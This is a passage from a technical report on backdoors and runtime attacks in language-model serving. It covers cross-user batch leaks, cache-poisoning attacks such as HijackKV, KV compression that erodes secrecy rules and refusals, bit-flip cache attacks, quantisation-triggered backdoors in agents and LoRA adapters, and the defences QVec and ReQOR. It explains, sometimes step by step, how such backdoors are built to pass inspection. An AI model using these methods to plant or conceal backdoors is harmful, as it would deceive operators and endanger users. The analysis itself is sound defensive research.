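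One version sends the victim's reply to the attacker, and another replaces the victim's reply with the attacker's. Both are memory copies that work whenever the trigger fires, so the team did not measure their success rates. Neither gives the attacker the victim's prompt, but a third version changes the model's internal activations so that the model repeats the prompt in its reply. At the best layer for each of three small models, this worked in 88% to 100% of trials, compared with at most 8% without the backdoor.

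The attacker cannot choose who shares the batch, so it is hard to target a particular person. Earlier, *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) described an attack that extracted another user's prompt from a model with no backdoor. The attacker filled almost all of an expert's places and used the competition for the last one to test guesses about the victim's text. The architectural backdoor is much more efficient and doesn't need a mixture of experts.

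Küchler and colleagues propose detecting such leaks with the Batch Isolation Checker, which analyses a model's architecture before deployment. It numbers the users in an imaginary batch and works out, operation by operation, whose input could have influenced each value. For each value, it stores only the smallest and largest of those users' numbers. These are both 2 if the value depends on user 2 alone, but 2 and 5 if it depends on users 2 and 5, so a difference between them reveals mixing. The model's weights have a neutral label that changes neither number. If the checker finds that every output depends only on its own user, it has proved that the architecture keeps users separate.

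The team applied the checker to 1,680 model files from Hugging Face. It proved 361 safe and found leaks in 269, all caused by the dynamic quantisation described earlier. The other 1,050 got neither result. The checker requires the size of every array in advance and a rule for every operation in the model. Each proof also covers only one set of input sizes, so an operator has to repeat the analysis for every set in use.

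This check would be of limited help against batch-size triggers. It should flag the models in *Capacity Overflow*, because expert caps let one user's tokens displace another's, but it should also flag a harmless model with the same caps. It could miss a simpler backdoor in which an altered architecture reads the batch size from the dimensions of its input. A backdoor that used only this number would keep every user's data separate, so the checker would pass it at every batch size.

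### Why load and latency rise together

When a server gets busy, its batches grow and its replies usually slow down. Oncescu and colleagues approximate the time that a mixture layer takes for each step of generation as

time = bT + aBk,

where T is the number of different experts the batch needs, b is the time to fetch one expert's weights from memory, B is the batch size, and a is the time an expert takes to process one token. At moderate batch sizes, fetching takes most of the time. If tokens choose evenly among Qwen3's 128 experts, eight at a time, the expected number of experts is

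T = 128 × (1 − (1 − 8/128)ᴮ).

This gives 8 active experts for one token and about 82 for 16 tokens, so the layer can take up to ten times as long even though each token still uses only eight. *XShare* (2026) reports that batches of 32 and 64 activated 62% and 95% of the experts. When the experts are on different GPUs, all of the GPUs must also wait for the busiest one. Requests may also wait in a queue before they join a batch.

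Heavy load causes both larger batches and slower replies, so a backdoor triggered by large batches would tend to appear in slow replies. An operator reading the logs might conclude that the model was reacting to the delay, which it cannot detect. Batch size and delay don't always rise together, which helps distinguish the two explanations. A poor network connection would slow a reply without triggering the backdoor, while a large batch on a faster machine could trigger it in a quick reply.

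The correlation between latency and the backdoor's activation could also weaken or reverse. Lowering the capacity factor activates the *Capacity Overflow* backdoor, but it also reduces the experts' work, so it should speed up the affected layer. Slow replies could even help trigger the backdoor if an operator's software responded to them by lowering the capacity factor.

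## Cache hits, cache reuse and cache compression

Other users' traffic affects the cache as well as the batch. Whether a server still has the keys and values for a prompt depends on who sent the same text recently and how much memory the server has needed since. "Cache state" can mean several things, some of which change the model's calculation far more than others.

| Situation | How the calculation differs from a fresh one | What researchers have found |
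|---|---|---|
| The server reuses an opening passage that matches exactly | Rounding only | Side effects |
| The server reuses a passage it first processed after different text | The stored values reflect the earlier text | Side effects and runtime attacks |
| The server compresses the cache | The model loses access to some tokens | Side effects |
| A fault or an attacker alters the stored values | Any change is possible | Hardware faults and runtime attacks |

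In a runtime attack, the attacker leaves the model's weights alone and interferes while the model is in use.

### Exact reuse of an opening passage

With exact reuse, only the order of additions can differ. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) compared text generation with and without a KV cache in LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B, using 700 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, five random seeds and three ways of choosing tokens. All 31,500 pairs of outputs differed somewhere in 16-bit arithmetic (FP16), even when the model always picked the most likely token. After a switch to 32-bit arithmetic (FP32), the tokens were the same with and without the cache.

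Chodavarapu and Xu conclude that rounding is the only reason results differ with and without the cache, but their figures do not fit together well. They compared the two sets of next-token probabilities using KL divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. It averaged between 10.7 and 12.8 in the main experiment, but only about 0.11 for the same models in the FP16 half of the rounding test, where the flip rate (how often the chosen token changed) was about 1.1%. FP32 reduced that 0.11 to almost nothing, which is good evidence that rounding caused the small difference but does not explain one a hundred times larger. In Mistral, the activations with and without the cache also became nearly unrelated within the first layer, although Chodavarapu and Xu put the average rounding error at 0.036%. An unintended difference between the cached and uncached programs, such as a mistake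 in token positions, might account for some of this.

Turning off the KV cache is also different from missing the prompt cache, which is what matters for a cache-hit trigger. With the KV cache off, the program recomputes the whole text for every new token, which ordinary servers do not do. A server that misses its prompt cache has to process the opening passage again, but it still builds a KV cache for the reply.

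*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) directly compares cache hits with misses. Its main workload was 80 agent tasks, each with several user turns and about ten requests to the model. The requests used a fixed seed and no random sampling, and ran one at a time so that batching could not affect the results. With prompt caching off, repeated runs produced identical tokens and token probabilities. With caching on, the outputs of Qwen2.5-7B differed from the uncached ones in 37.4% of tasks with 16-bit weights and 82.5% with 4-bit weights. If each of ten requests had the same chance of introducing the first difference, that chance would be about 5% with 16-bit weights and 16% with 4-bit weights. Agents are especially sensitive because one changed token can alter a tool call, and the tool's result then changes everything that follows.

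Compressing the weights increased the effect mainly because of the routines that run compressed models. Going from 16-bit to 3-bit weights made near-ties between the two most likely tokens only about 1.2 times as common, but it made the cache's effect on the gap between those tokens 4.9 times as large. When the researchers ran the 4-bit weights through the 16-bit routines, divergence was about the same as for the 16-bit model.

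The differences were repeatable: each time the researchers restored the same cache state, the cached and uncached versions each reproduced their own earlier output, and the two outputs still differed. An attacker would need this repeatability, but would also need the differences to change outputs in a useful direction, for which there is less evidence. On GSM8K, some answers went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable change in overall accuracy. *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (2025) likewise found no loss of performance from prompt caching in reasoning models with at least 14 billion parameters, though an average score can hide changes in both directions.

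All of this is a side effect of rounding in ordinary models. Nobody trained them to respond to the cache.

### Stored text in a new context

Exact matching can make a server repeat work. If two users ask different questions and then paste in the same company handbook, the server has to process the handbook twice because the text before it differs. Some newer systems avoid this by reusing the stored values for any matching chunk of text, wherever it appears.

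Reusing a chunk's stored values in a new prompt is a problem because those values depend on the text that came before the chunk. In the first layer, a token's key and value depend only on the token itself and perhaps its position. Later layers work from activations that already include information from earlier tokens. The stored values for "the bank closed early" will therefore differ depending on whether the preceding paragraph was about rivers or mortgages, and reusing them carries part of the old context into the new prompt.

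*HIJACKKV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference by putting various passages before the same text. Compared with no preceding passage, the text's keys changed by roughly 50% and its values by 25%. In a separate test, noise of about 20% was enough to change a model's output.

This kind of reuse therefore causes errors even without an attacker. Llama-3.1-8B answered 73% of questions from the HotpotQA dataset correctly with no reuse, 58% when 30% of the context came from the cache, and 38% when half did. Developers reduce these errors by recomputing some of the reused tokens in their new context. Recomputing 10% of them, chosen by a method called CacheBlend, raised accuracy from 58% to 68%.

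HijackKV uses the same weakness for an attack. The attacker sends the shared service an ordinary request that places an optimised passage before a document other people are likely to use. The server stores the document's keys and values, which the passage has influenced. When another user sends a prompt containing only the harmless document and a question, the server reuses them and the model gives the attacker's chosen answer.

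Zhang and colleagues tested three models with about 8 billion parameters on 200 questions from each of four datasets. When 30% of the context came from the cache and none of it was recomputed, the models gave the attacker's exact answer 90% to 100% of the time. Recomputing 10% of the reused tokens changed the range to 75% to 100%, and recomputing half of them lowered the average on HotpotQA to 39%. In longer conversations, the attack still succeeded about 55% of the time after 1,024 tokens of unrelated text.

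Optimising the passage makes a large difference. A random passage of the same length never produced the chosen answer, and plain misinformation produced it 23.5% of the time. In most of these tests, the attacker optimised the passage on a copy of the target model. A passage optimised on Llama-3.1-8B produced the chosen answer only about 37% of the time on Llama-3.3-70B, though it changed the answer in some way about twice as often.

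The attack also requires a server that shares chunks between users and has not already stored a clean copy of the document. Very popular documents are hard to target because another user has usually loaded them first. If the server always processes each document on its own before storing it, the attacker has little opportunity to affect the stored values with the passage.

To a user, HijackKV would look much like a backdoor triggered by a cache hit, because the same model and prompt give a correct answer on a miss and the attacker's answer on a hit. But it is a runtime attack with its payload in the cache, so clearing the cache removes the payload, and another server running the same weights is unaffected.

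Zhang and colleagues consider exact reuse secure against this attack because identical openings give identical stored values (apart from rounding), which leaves no room for someone else's text. This assumes that the server fetches the right entry. Servers look up stored blocks using short keys, and *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) notes that if two keys collide, a request can read another prompt's blocks.

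A related attack exploits systems that save a model's past reasoning to help with later questions. Zhu, Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning*, used only a chat interface to make a model write misleading reasoning followed by a harmless-looking response. The system discarded the reasoning and kept the response's cached values, but the reasoning had already influenced those values. The attack succeeded up to 79% of the time when the attacker knew the later question exactly, and 16% to 46% of the time when the later question was a different one on a related subject. A detector that read the saved responses flagged 1% of them. Because the saved response also contains the attacker's chosen answer, some of the effect may come from its visible text. Recomputing the cached values from that text alone would show how much.

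### Compression and eviction

The cached keys and values from a long conversation can fill a GPU's memory. Many methods for shrinking the cache evict the entries for tokens that seem unimportant. The user's text stays the same, but the model can no longer attend to the evicted tokens. If those tokens belonged to an instruction, the model may stop following it.

*The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (Chen, Geh et al., 2025) tested five eviction methods on Llama3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B and found that instructions in the same prompt failed at different rates. In the main example, the system prompt contained a rule against revealing its contents, followed by an instruction about how to answer. The researchers compressed only the system prompt, then asked the model to repeat its instructions.

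With little compression, the models mostly refused to reveal the system prompt. As compression increased, they began to reveal it while still following the instruction about how to answer. At very high compression they revealed less, because too little of the text remained for them to reproduce. Someone who tested only an uncompressed model and a heavily compressed one could miss the range in which the models revealed the most.

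The eviction methods removed more of the secrecy rule than of the other instruction. StreamingLLM, for example, keeps only the first few tokens and the most recent ones, so it drops most of a rule near the beginning. When Chen and colleagues put the secrecy rule last, eviction harmed the other instruction more, though the pattern did not reverse exactly.

Their "fair" eviction keeps the same fraction of each instruction. If b_X and b_Y are the numbers of tokens kept from two instructions of lengths n_X and n_Y, the rule is

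b_X / n_X = b_Y / n_Y.

Suppose a 60-token secrecy rule comes before a 140-token instruction, and the cache has room for 100 tokens. Fair eviction keeps half of each, which is 30 tokens of the rule and 70 of the instruction. A method that favours recent text might keep 5 and 95, which would preserve most of the instruction but make the secrecy rule useless. Fair eviction helped StreamingLLM considerably but made little difference to some other methods. It also doesn't guarantee that the most important words survive. Protecting the secrecy rule's key phrase from eviction improved results further.

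Compression may also weaken a model's refusals. In *AnchorKV*, Ni and Lao (2026) used FastKV, a compression method that passes only some of the prompt's tokens to a model's later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, keeping 25% of the tokens raised the average success rate over ten random seeds from 44.0% to 50.6% for jailbreak prompts generated with the same model, and from 29.9% to 63.2% for those generated with a Mistral model.

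Ni and Lao suggest that the text wrapped around a harmful request attracts most of the model's attention, so FastKV evicts the request itself and leaves later layers without enough evidence to refuse. Their remedy does not fit this explanation very well. It lowers the retention score of tokens that resemble harmful prompts, which makes FastKV more likely to evict them, yet the attack success rate fell from 68% to 13%. A much stronger penalty raised it to 78%.

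This could be partly because the study counted an attack as successful if the reply lacked a standard refusal phrase such as "I apologize". If compression made the model lose the harmful words, it might answer some other, harmless question and still count as jailbroken. The results show that compression changes how often this model refuses, but they are weaker evidence that the model gives more dangerous help.

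These failures are side effects of compression, but they can resemble a backdoor. A service that compresses its system prompt once and reuses the result would always have the problem, but one that starts evicting tokens when a conversation gets long or memory runs short might follow its secrecy rule in every short test and break it later. Chen and colleagues compressed fixed prompts in advance, so they did not measure how often this happens as a conversation grows. An investigator who saw it could easily suspect a length trigger of the kind Wen and colleagues trained, even though the model had only lost part of its instructions.

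### Corrupted cache contents

An attacker who can write to the cache can change a model's output without exploiting reuse or compression. In *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, Ganesh, Iyer and Ananthan (2025) asked four Qwen3 models to explain espresso extraction and, partway through the answer, replaced a block of the model's cached history with values from an explanation of the life cycle of stars. In 64 of 324 configurations, the model switched to explaining stars.

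In all 64 successes, the researchers had overwritten every layer. The settings they list imply 108 such configurations, for a success rate of about 59%. Overwriting a quarter of the layers never changed the topic. Some models switched to writing about nebulae and black holes but still finished with a table about coffee, presumably because the untouched part of the cache contained the original request.

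*CacheTrap* (Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues, 2025) controlled simpler outputs with a far smaller change, flipping a single bit in the cache while a model answered multiple-choice or classification questions. In five open models, a flip at the right location produced the attacker's chosen answer between 97% and 100% of the time, whatever the question. One bit can have such a large effect because, in the 16-bit number format FP16, flipping the most significant bit of the exponent turns 0.5 into 32,768, and a value that large can outweigh everything else the model is attending to.

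CacheTrap does not alter the model's weights, and each model's accuracy was unchanged when the bit was not flipped. The researchers found locations for the flip by studying a public model with the same architecture, and these locations still worked on versions that had been trained further. This suggests that the weakness comes from large values that related models share, and that an attacker does not need to train a backdoor into the model.

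The team also carried out the attack on real hardware, an Nvidia A6000 GPU, by accessing nearby memory so rapidly that the target bit changed. A real attacker would have to run code on the victim's GPU and place the cache in a vulnerable part of its memory. Error-correcting memory is the main hardware defence, although it slows some workloads and earlier attacks have bypassed it. The tasks had only four to six possible answers, so the results do not show that changing one bit can make a model write a chosen paragraph.

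Al Nahian and colleagues call the attack a Trojan (another word for a backdoor) and the flipped bit its trigger. Under this report's definition, it is a runtime attack, because the harmful behaviour is not in the model before the attacker intervenes. Checking the weights or retraining on clean data would not address the cause.

Accidental faults can produce a more confusing pattern, in which errors depend on a particular prompt and a cache hit even though no attacker is involved. According to *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, a flipped bit in a shared cache block persists and affects only the requests that use that block. Most such flips change the output without making it nonsense. If a fault damaged the cached system prompt of one company's chatbot, its customers might get odd answers until the server discarded the block, while everyone else using the same model would see nothing wrong.

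### What a trained cache-hit backdoor would need

No published study appears to describe a backdoor trained to respond to a cache hit or to cache compression. A backdoor triggered by exact cache reuse would probably be difficult to build.

Data poisoning alone could not create a backdoor triggered by a cache hit, because the text in a training example is the same on a hit and a miss. If an attacker paired the same prompt with a normal answer in one example and a harmful answer in another, the model could not distinguish which example represented the hit. The attacker would have to control the training process or edit the weights, and run the model both with and without a cache hit to find a usable difference between the two calculations.

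The difference would then have to be consistent across prompts. Let a be the model's internal activations on a miss and a + δ its activations on a hit. To detect hits in general, the model needs a direction w for which w·δ usually has the same sign and is large compared with the usual variation in w·a between prompts. With exact reuse, δ is rounding error. It depends on the text, the hardware and how much of the prompt was in the cache, and nobody has identified a direction that δ shares across prompts. The GSM8K answers that changed in both directions are weak evidence against a shared direction.

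Researchers could test whether a model's activations differ between cache hits and misses by recording them for many prompts under both conditions, training a probe to tell them apart, and trying it on new prompts. If the probe succeeded, the model would have a signal that a backdoor could use. Failure would be reassuring but not conclusive, because an attacker who controlled the weights might be able to amplify a difference too faint to detect in a clean model.

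A backdoor for a single prompt seems more feasible. An attacker could try to create a near-tie in a language model, as Möller and colleagues did in image classifiers, so that a chosen prompt gave one answer on a cache hit and another on a miss. The backdoor would probably be fragile, since a different chip, a software update or a few more cached tokens would change the rounding. Serving software that adds numbers in the same order for cached and uncached text would remove the signal. *Same Request, Different Answer* describes an optional mode in the SGLang server that is reported to give consistent output in both cases with two of its three attention routines.

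Approximate reuse and compression are more promising for an attacker because they change the calculation much more. A 25% change in the stored values is far larger than rounding error, and evicted tokens are missing. The changes may also have features in common. For example, a reused passage's stored values may contain no trace of the text that now precedes it. Whether a model could learn to recognise such a feature is untested.

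A backdoored model could most easily detect a cache hit through text in its context. The llama.cpp server reports with every response how many prompt tokens came from the cache. If an agent's software copied that number into the conversation, an attacker could train a backdoor to trigger on it, as with a date or a token budget.

A backdoor with a different trigger could also appear to respond to the cache. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) found that requests to a production service usually either reused most of the previous turn's context or started fresh. In the coding sessions that *TraceLab* (2026) examined, about 96% of prompt tokens came from the cache. The share was 97.5% for requests after a tool result and 84.4% for requests after a user message. In one session, a ten-minute pause caused a miss. A backdoor triggered by tool results or by the number of turns would therefore appear mostly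 on cache hits, but it should still fire if an investigator forced the server to process the same text without the cache.

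## Quantised, early-exit and compiled models, and different hardware, as triggers

Engineers usually meet a latency target or memory limit by changing the model. They may store its weights in fewer bits, let easy inputs leave the network early, compile it into faster code or move it to another chip. In the notation f_θ(x; h), these steps alter θ, h or the path through the network, but not the user's input x. Engineers often take them after the safety checks, so an attacker who can guess which steps they will take can publish a model that behaves well until it is changed in that way.

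### How rounding leaves room for a backdoor

Quantisation rounds every weight to one of a small number of permitted values. In the simplest scheme, these values are evenly spaced, a distance s apart, and a weight w becomes

ŵ = s × round(w / s).

With s = 0.1, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 rounds to 0.3, so many different full-precision models turn into the same quantised model.

Suppose a toy model has three weights, adds them up when it receives a dangerous request, and refuses if the total is above 1. If each weight is 0.26, the total is 0.78 and the model complies. If each is 0.34, the total is 1.02 and it refuses. Quantising either version rounds each weight to 0.3, for a total of 0.9, so the quantised model complies. An attacker can start with the first version and raise its weights to 0.34, so that the model the buyer inspects refuses but its quantised version is as harmful as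 before.

Real attacks use quantisation to trigger misbehaviour in models with billions of weights. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages. The attacker first trains the model to misbehave, then works out the range within which each weight can move without rounding to a different value. Finally, the attacker trains the model to behave well while keeping every weight inside its range. When the owner quantises the model with standard, unmodified software, rounding removes the changes made in the last stage and restores the misbehaviour.

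The attacker needs control of the weights, so the threat comes more from downloaded models than from poisoned data. In the basic version of the attack, quantisation alone triggers the backdoor, with no special input.

Kazuki Egashira and colleagues brought this method to language models in 2024, after earlier work on image classifiers. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (Yang, Tsai and Yu, 2026) gives results for the 2024 attacks in three common formats: INT8, which uses 8 bits per weight, and NF4 and FP4, which use 4. One attack made Gemma-2B insert a chosen keyword into its answers. The keyword appeared in 0.07% of answers at full precision and in 80–93% after quantisation. In StarCoder-1B, a coding model, the share of secure code fell from 49–80% to below 5%. An attack that made Gemma-2B refuse harmless requests was weaker, raising the refusal rate from about 2% to 26–61%.

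### Agents that misuse their tools after quantisation

The 2024 attacks changed text that a person would read. In *AGENTQ*, Liu and Yan (2026) applied the idea to agents, whose output can be a command that software runs immediately. They first tried the existing method unchanged. The payload appeared in 93% to 100% of triggered cases after quantisation, but the agent had become nearly useless. It tended to make about five tool calls on ordinary requests that needed only one, so an operator would have discarded it before the backdoor did any damage.

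AgentQ avoids this by changing only part of the network, so that the layers most important for formatting tool calls stay intact. Liu and Yan tested six models from the Qwen3.5 and Hammer2.1 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The payloads were a call to an unwanted diagnostic tool, a marker slipped into an otherwise correct call, and a recommendation for a particular travel company. For every model and payload, the attack success rate was zero at full precision and between 76% and 100% after quantisation. The quantised figures are for whichever of the three formats worked best for the attack in each case, so an operator who chose another format might see a lower rate.

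This backdoor needs both a quantised model and a trigger in the text, such as a particular phrase. Without the phrase, the quantised agents never called the diagnostic tool and inserted the marker in at most 13% of cases. A tester who quantised the model but used only ordinary requests could therefore miss the backdoor.

The phrase can also reach the model through the output of a tool it calls. When Liu and Yan tested this with the 9-billion-parameter agent, the payload appeared in all 30 trials after quantisation and in none at full precision. In a simulated banking task, the quantised agent copied an account value into an outgoing payment in all 20 trials for each secret tested. Liu and Yan also served one set of weights from two endpoints that differed only in their quantisation setting. The 16-bit endpoint behaved normally, while the NF4 endpoint produced the payload on every probe.

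Restricting the agent's output to valid tool calls stopped it from calling the diagnostic tool but did not block the marker, which was inside a valid call. Statistics on how close the weights were to their rounding boundaries did not help either, because they matched the clean model's to three or four significant figures.

### Whether the attack survives a different quantiser

The publisher of a model usually cannot know which quantiser its users will choose. Dardini and colleagues tested how much this matters with two translation models, NLLB-200 and M2M100, which they trained to swap the terms for friend and foe when translating military radio messages from English into Ukrainian. Neither model swapped any terms at 16-bit precision. With the quantiser the attack targeted, M2M100 swapped 83% in INT8 and 85% in NF4, and NLLB-200 swapped 82% in NF4. NLLB-200's INT8 rate is less certain because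 the paper gives 56% in one experiment and 84% in another without explaining the difference.

The researchers then took models built for INT8 and ran them in the 4-bit formats NF4 and FP4. NLLB still swapped 46% of the terms in NF4 but only 5% in FP4. M2M100's rate fell from 86% in INT8 to 5% in NF4. The number of bits therefore doesn't reliably predict whether an attack will carry over. That depends on whether the new format happens to round the weights back to something close to the harmful model.

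Such a mismatch does not reliably protect an owner. When the researchers changed which parts of the network the final clean-up stage could alter, NLLB's NF4 rate rose from 46% to 72%, with no measured loss of translation quality. The same change barely affected M2M100. The messages were synthetic and followed templates, which may have made the swap easier to learn than it would be from real radio traffic.

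In a second experiment, Dardini and colleagues made two small language models summarise political articles with a more right-wing slant after quantisation. The shift was between 0.22 and 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the "clean" stage had trained the models on left-leaning text, so the experiment compares two opposed slants rather than a slanted model with a neutral one. The attack transferred badly between quantisation formats, and in models built for INT8, the right-wing slant disappeared under NF4.

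AgentQ targets NF4, FP4 and INT8 together, so the attacker doesn't have to guess which of the three will be used. In a small test by Liu and Yan with two quantisers they had not targeted, the attack succeeded 87% of the time with AWQ and never with GPTQ. AWQ rounds each weight separately on a fixed grid, whereas GPTQ adjusts later weights to compensate for errors in earlier ones, so the attacker's allowed ranges no longer apply. However, GPTQ did not remove harmful behaviour in general, since the model from before the clean-up stage, which misbehaved at full precision, still misbehaved after GPTQ.

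### Adapters that exploit someone else's quantised model

All of these attacks require the victim to download an untrusted model. In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the model comes from a trusted source and only a small add-on, a LoRA adapter, is malicious. LoRA adapters are a common way to specialise a large model with little computation. If W is a matrix of the model's weights, the adapter adds a correction ΔW, which takes far less space to store than W, and the adapted layer uses W + ΔW. When the owner quantises the model, the layer uses Q(W) + ΔW, where Q(W) is the rounded matrix.

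The attacker cannot change W, but can download the public model, quantise it and compute the rounding error Q(W) − W. The attacker then trains the adapter to give a wrong decision only when that error is present. The input and the adapter are identical with or without the error, so the adapter has to respond to the error itself. Quantisation error is a far better signal than the rounding differences from an exact cache hit, because it is much larger and, for a given quantiser, the same for every prompt.

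Li and colleagues built malicious versions of three published adapters. The first moderated content and had to pass a restricted category of request as safe. The second labelled the sentiment of financial text and had to call negative text neutral. The third chose which function an agent should call and had to replace one function with another. The table shows how often each made the attacker's chosen decision on the targeted inputs.

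| Task | Full precision | Five 4-bit methods used in training | Other 4-bit toolkits | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content moderation | 7.3% | 48–94% | 44% | 12% |
| Financial sentiment | 1.3% | 94–100% | 40–78% | 16% |
| Function calling | 0% | 88–98% | 44–55% | 12% |

The 7.3% for content moderation does not indicate the attack, because the original adapter made the same error equally often. The adapters also kept working, though less reliably, when the researchers changed the settings of a known quantiser. The rate hardly changed for the first two tasks with AWQ, but with GPTQ the rate for function calling fell from 97% to 33% in the worst case.

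Merging the adapter into the model before quantising changes the rounding error that the adapter was trained on. This lowered the average success rate to between 43% and 63%, with large differences between quantisation methods. Merging almost eliminated the function-calling attack with AWQ, but its success rate stayed at 98% with plain rounding.

The malicious adapters resembled the originals in size and other simple weight statistics, so inspecting the file would not have exposed them. Running the same labelled examples on the full-precision and quantised models exposed them in at least 99% of test batches. The best repair in the study was to train the adapter further on the quantised model with up to 256 trusted examples. This reduced average attack success to 5.9% for moderation, 0.5% for sentiment and zero for function calling, and lowered accuracy on clean inputs by at most 1.5 points.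 Halving the adapter's effect also worked well for function calling, but it left 30% of the sentiment attack in place and lowered that task's accuracy by 22 points. Deleting the smallest 30% of the adapter's weights did very little.

### Removing the backdoor with task arithmetic

An owner who has to quantise a suspect model would like to remove any such backdoor without knowing what it does. Yang and colleagues propose a method called QVec, based on task arithmetic, in which researchers add or subtract the difference between two models' weights as if it were a skill. Here the difference is the one that quantisation causes, δ = Q(W) − W. QVec moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction,

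W′ = W − αδ,

and then quantises W′. The number α sets the size of the step.

In the toy model, each weight of 0.34 rounds to 0.3, so δ is −0.04. With α = 0.3, each weight moves to 0.34 + 0.012 = 0.352, which rounds to 0.4. The three weights now total 1.2, and the quantised model refuses the dangerous request. A weight of 0.32 would move only to 0.326 and still round to 0.3. QVec therefore changes the rounding of weights already close to a boundary.

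The example also shows why the method has a drawback. Rounding 0.34 to 0.4 introduces an error of 0.06 instead of 0.04, and larger rounding errors usually make a model perform worse. Why the method works on real models is less clear. One explanation would be that the attacker's clean-up stage leaves many weights near a boundary, but Liu and Yan found no such crowding in AgentQ, so QVec might be less effective against that attack.

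In Yang and colleagues' tests, QVec brought the keyword's rate in Gemma-2B's answers back down to 0.07% in all three formats. Needless refusals fell to between 3% and 10%. The share of StarCoder-1B's code that was secure rose to between 77% and 90%, higher than the attacked model's share at full precision. In the keyword test, Gemma-2B's MMLU score fell by about one point in INT8 and FP4, but by seven points in NF4.

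QVec needs a suitable α, which is hard to choose in practice. Yang and colleagues pick the value with the lowest attack success rate among those that preserve enough accuracy, but an owner would already need to know the attack to measure that rate.

### Restoring the full-precision calculation with ReQOR

*ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) avoids this problem by using the suspect model's own full-precision version as the reference. That version behaves well, or it would not have passed inspection. ReQOR looks for the changes quantisation made to the model's internal calculations and reverses the most important ones.

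ReQOR runs the quantised model on 50 harmless prompts and records the input z to each module. It then gives z to both the full-precision module f_F and the quantised module f_Q, and measures f_F(z) − f_Q(z). Both receive the same input, so the difference can come only from that module's own rounding. Comparing the full-precision and quantised models layer by layer on the same prompt would not isolate this rounding, because a difference at the tenth layer could also come from any of the first nine.

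These differences tend to lie along a few main directions. ReQOR finds them by singular value decomposition, a standard way to extract the strongest patterns from a table of numbers, and restores the full-precision output along them:

f_repaired(z) = f_Q(z) + P(f_F(z) − f_Q(z)).

P keeps only the part of the difference that lies along the chosen directions. For the linear modules involved, the correction reduces to a small adapter that the owner computes once, with no further training. The owner does not need the full-precision model afterwards.

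Seo and colleagues tested the method on four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters against three attacks, including the 2024 one. The payloads made the models insert content, refuse requests needlessly or comply with harmful ones. They also tested a newer attack that adds a few extremely large weights. Many quantisers set the spacing s from the largest weight in a group, so one huge weight widens the spacing until all the other weights in the group round to zero.

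| Defence | Highest success rate left by the three attacks | Change in MMLU score, in points | Success rate left by the large-weight attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | – | 68.2% |
| Random noise added to the weights | 10.9% | −2.7 to +0.7 | 58.7% |
| QVec | 6.2% | −11.4 to −4.9 | 65.6% |
| QuantGuard | 63.0% | −0.3 to +1.4 | 69.4% |
| ReQOR, 32 directions | 11.8% | +0.5 to +2.3 | 6.9% |
| ReQOR, all directions | 11.3% | +0.9 to +3.2 | 0.3% |

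The first column averages the results for each combination of model, attack and payload over the three formats, then gives the worst. By this measure, ReQOR looks a little worse than QVec, but full ReQOR left less than 4% in most cases. QVec's losses on MMLU are larger here than in most of Yang and colleagues' tests, probably because Seo and colleagues fixed α at 0.3 instead of tuning it for each model. QuantGuard, which adjusts the rounding of individual weights, failed badly in one case and otherwise left less than 4%. Random noise did surprisingly well, but only at the right strength. With a tenth as much noise, up to 48% of one attack survived, and with ten times as much, the model's general ability collapsed.

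ReQOR raises the MMLU score because it undoes some of the ordinary damage from quantisation along with the backdoor, but the repaired model uses more memory. The models averaged 9.74 GiB at 32 bits, 2.81 GiB after quantisation and 4.90 GiB after ReQOR restored every direction. A plain 16-bit copy would need about half the 32-bit size, or 4.87 GiB, so an owner with room for the full repair might as well skip quantisation. The version with 32 directions is more practical because it needs only 2.90 GiB.

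In three test cases, restoring the 32 strongest directions removed the backdoor completely, while restoring 32 random directions left most of it in place. This is good evidence that the backdoor produces large changes inside the quantised model even when the prompts are harmless.

That could also be ReQOR's weak point. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might design a backdoor that hardly shows on harmless prompts. They tested neither such a backdoor nor AgentQ, which has almost no effect until a phrase appears. Still, ReQOR used only harmless prompts and stopped models from complying with harmful ones, which gives some reason for optimism. In Qwen2.5-3B, for example, the 2024 attack's success rate on harmful prompts fell from 82% to zero.

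### Early exits and the compute budget

An early-exit network saves time by answering from a middle layer when the input is easy. An engineer attaches small extra classifiers, called exits, to several layers of an ordinary classifier and trains them. The input passes through the network until one exit is confident enough, and the remaining layers don't run. On a phone or a sensor, the first few layers can run on the device, so that only difficult inputs go to a server.

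Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind Your Heart*, built a backdoor that stays dormant until someone adds early exits to the model. They trained the early layers of an image classifier to assign any picture with a small checkerboard in the corner to the attacker's chosen class, and the later layers to undo this. A picture with the checkerboard therefore gets a normal label if it passes through the whole network, but the attacker's label if it leaves at an early exit. The *Capacity Overflow* backdoor also had a later layer that cancelled an earlier one.

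The team tested three kinds of network on four image datasets. Without early exits, the checkerboard produced the chosen label at most 1.8% of the time. Adding exits raised the rate to between 40.5% and 99.9%, even though the exits were trained on clean data and the attacker did not know where they would go. All the rates below 77% came from MobileNet. The researchers attribute this to its slower learning, which also made it less accurate on clean images.

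Three backdoor detectors found no backdoors in the networks without exits. However, one network scored 1.998 on Neural Cleanse, just under the threshold of 2 at which that detector flags a network. Further training on clean data before adding the exits still left attack success rates of 53% to 99.5%.

One visible clue was that the networks without exits made many more mistakes when the checkerboard was in the corner, although they rarely output the attacker's label. VGG-16's accuracy on one set of images fell from 89% to 67%. The checkerboard covers part of the picture, which may explain some of the drop. Testing a clean network on the same pictures would show how much.

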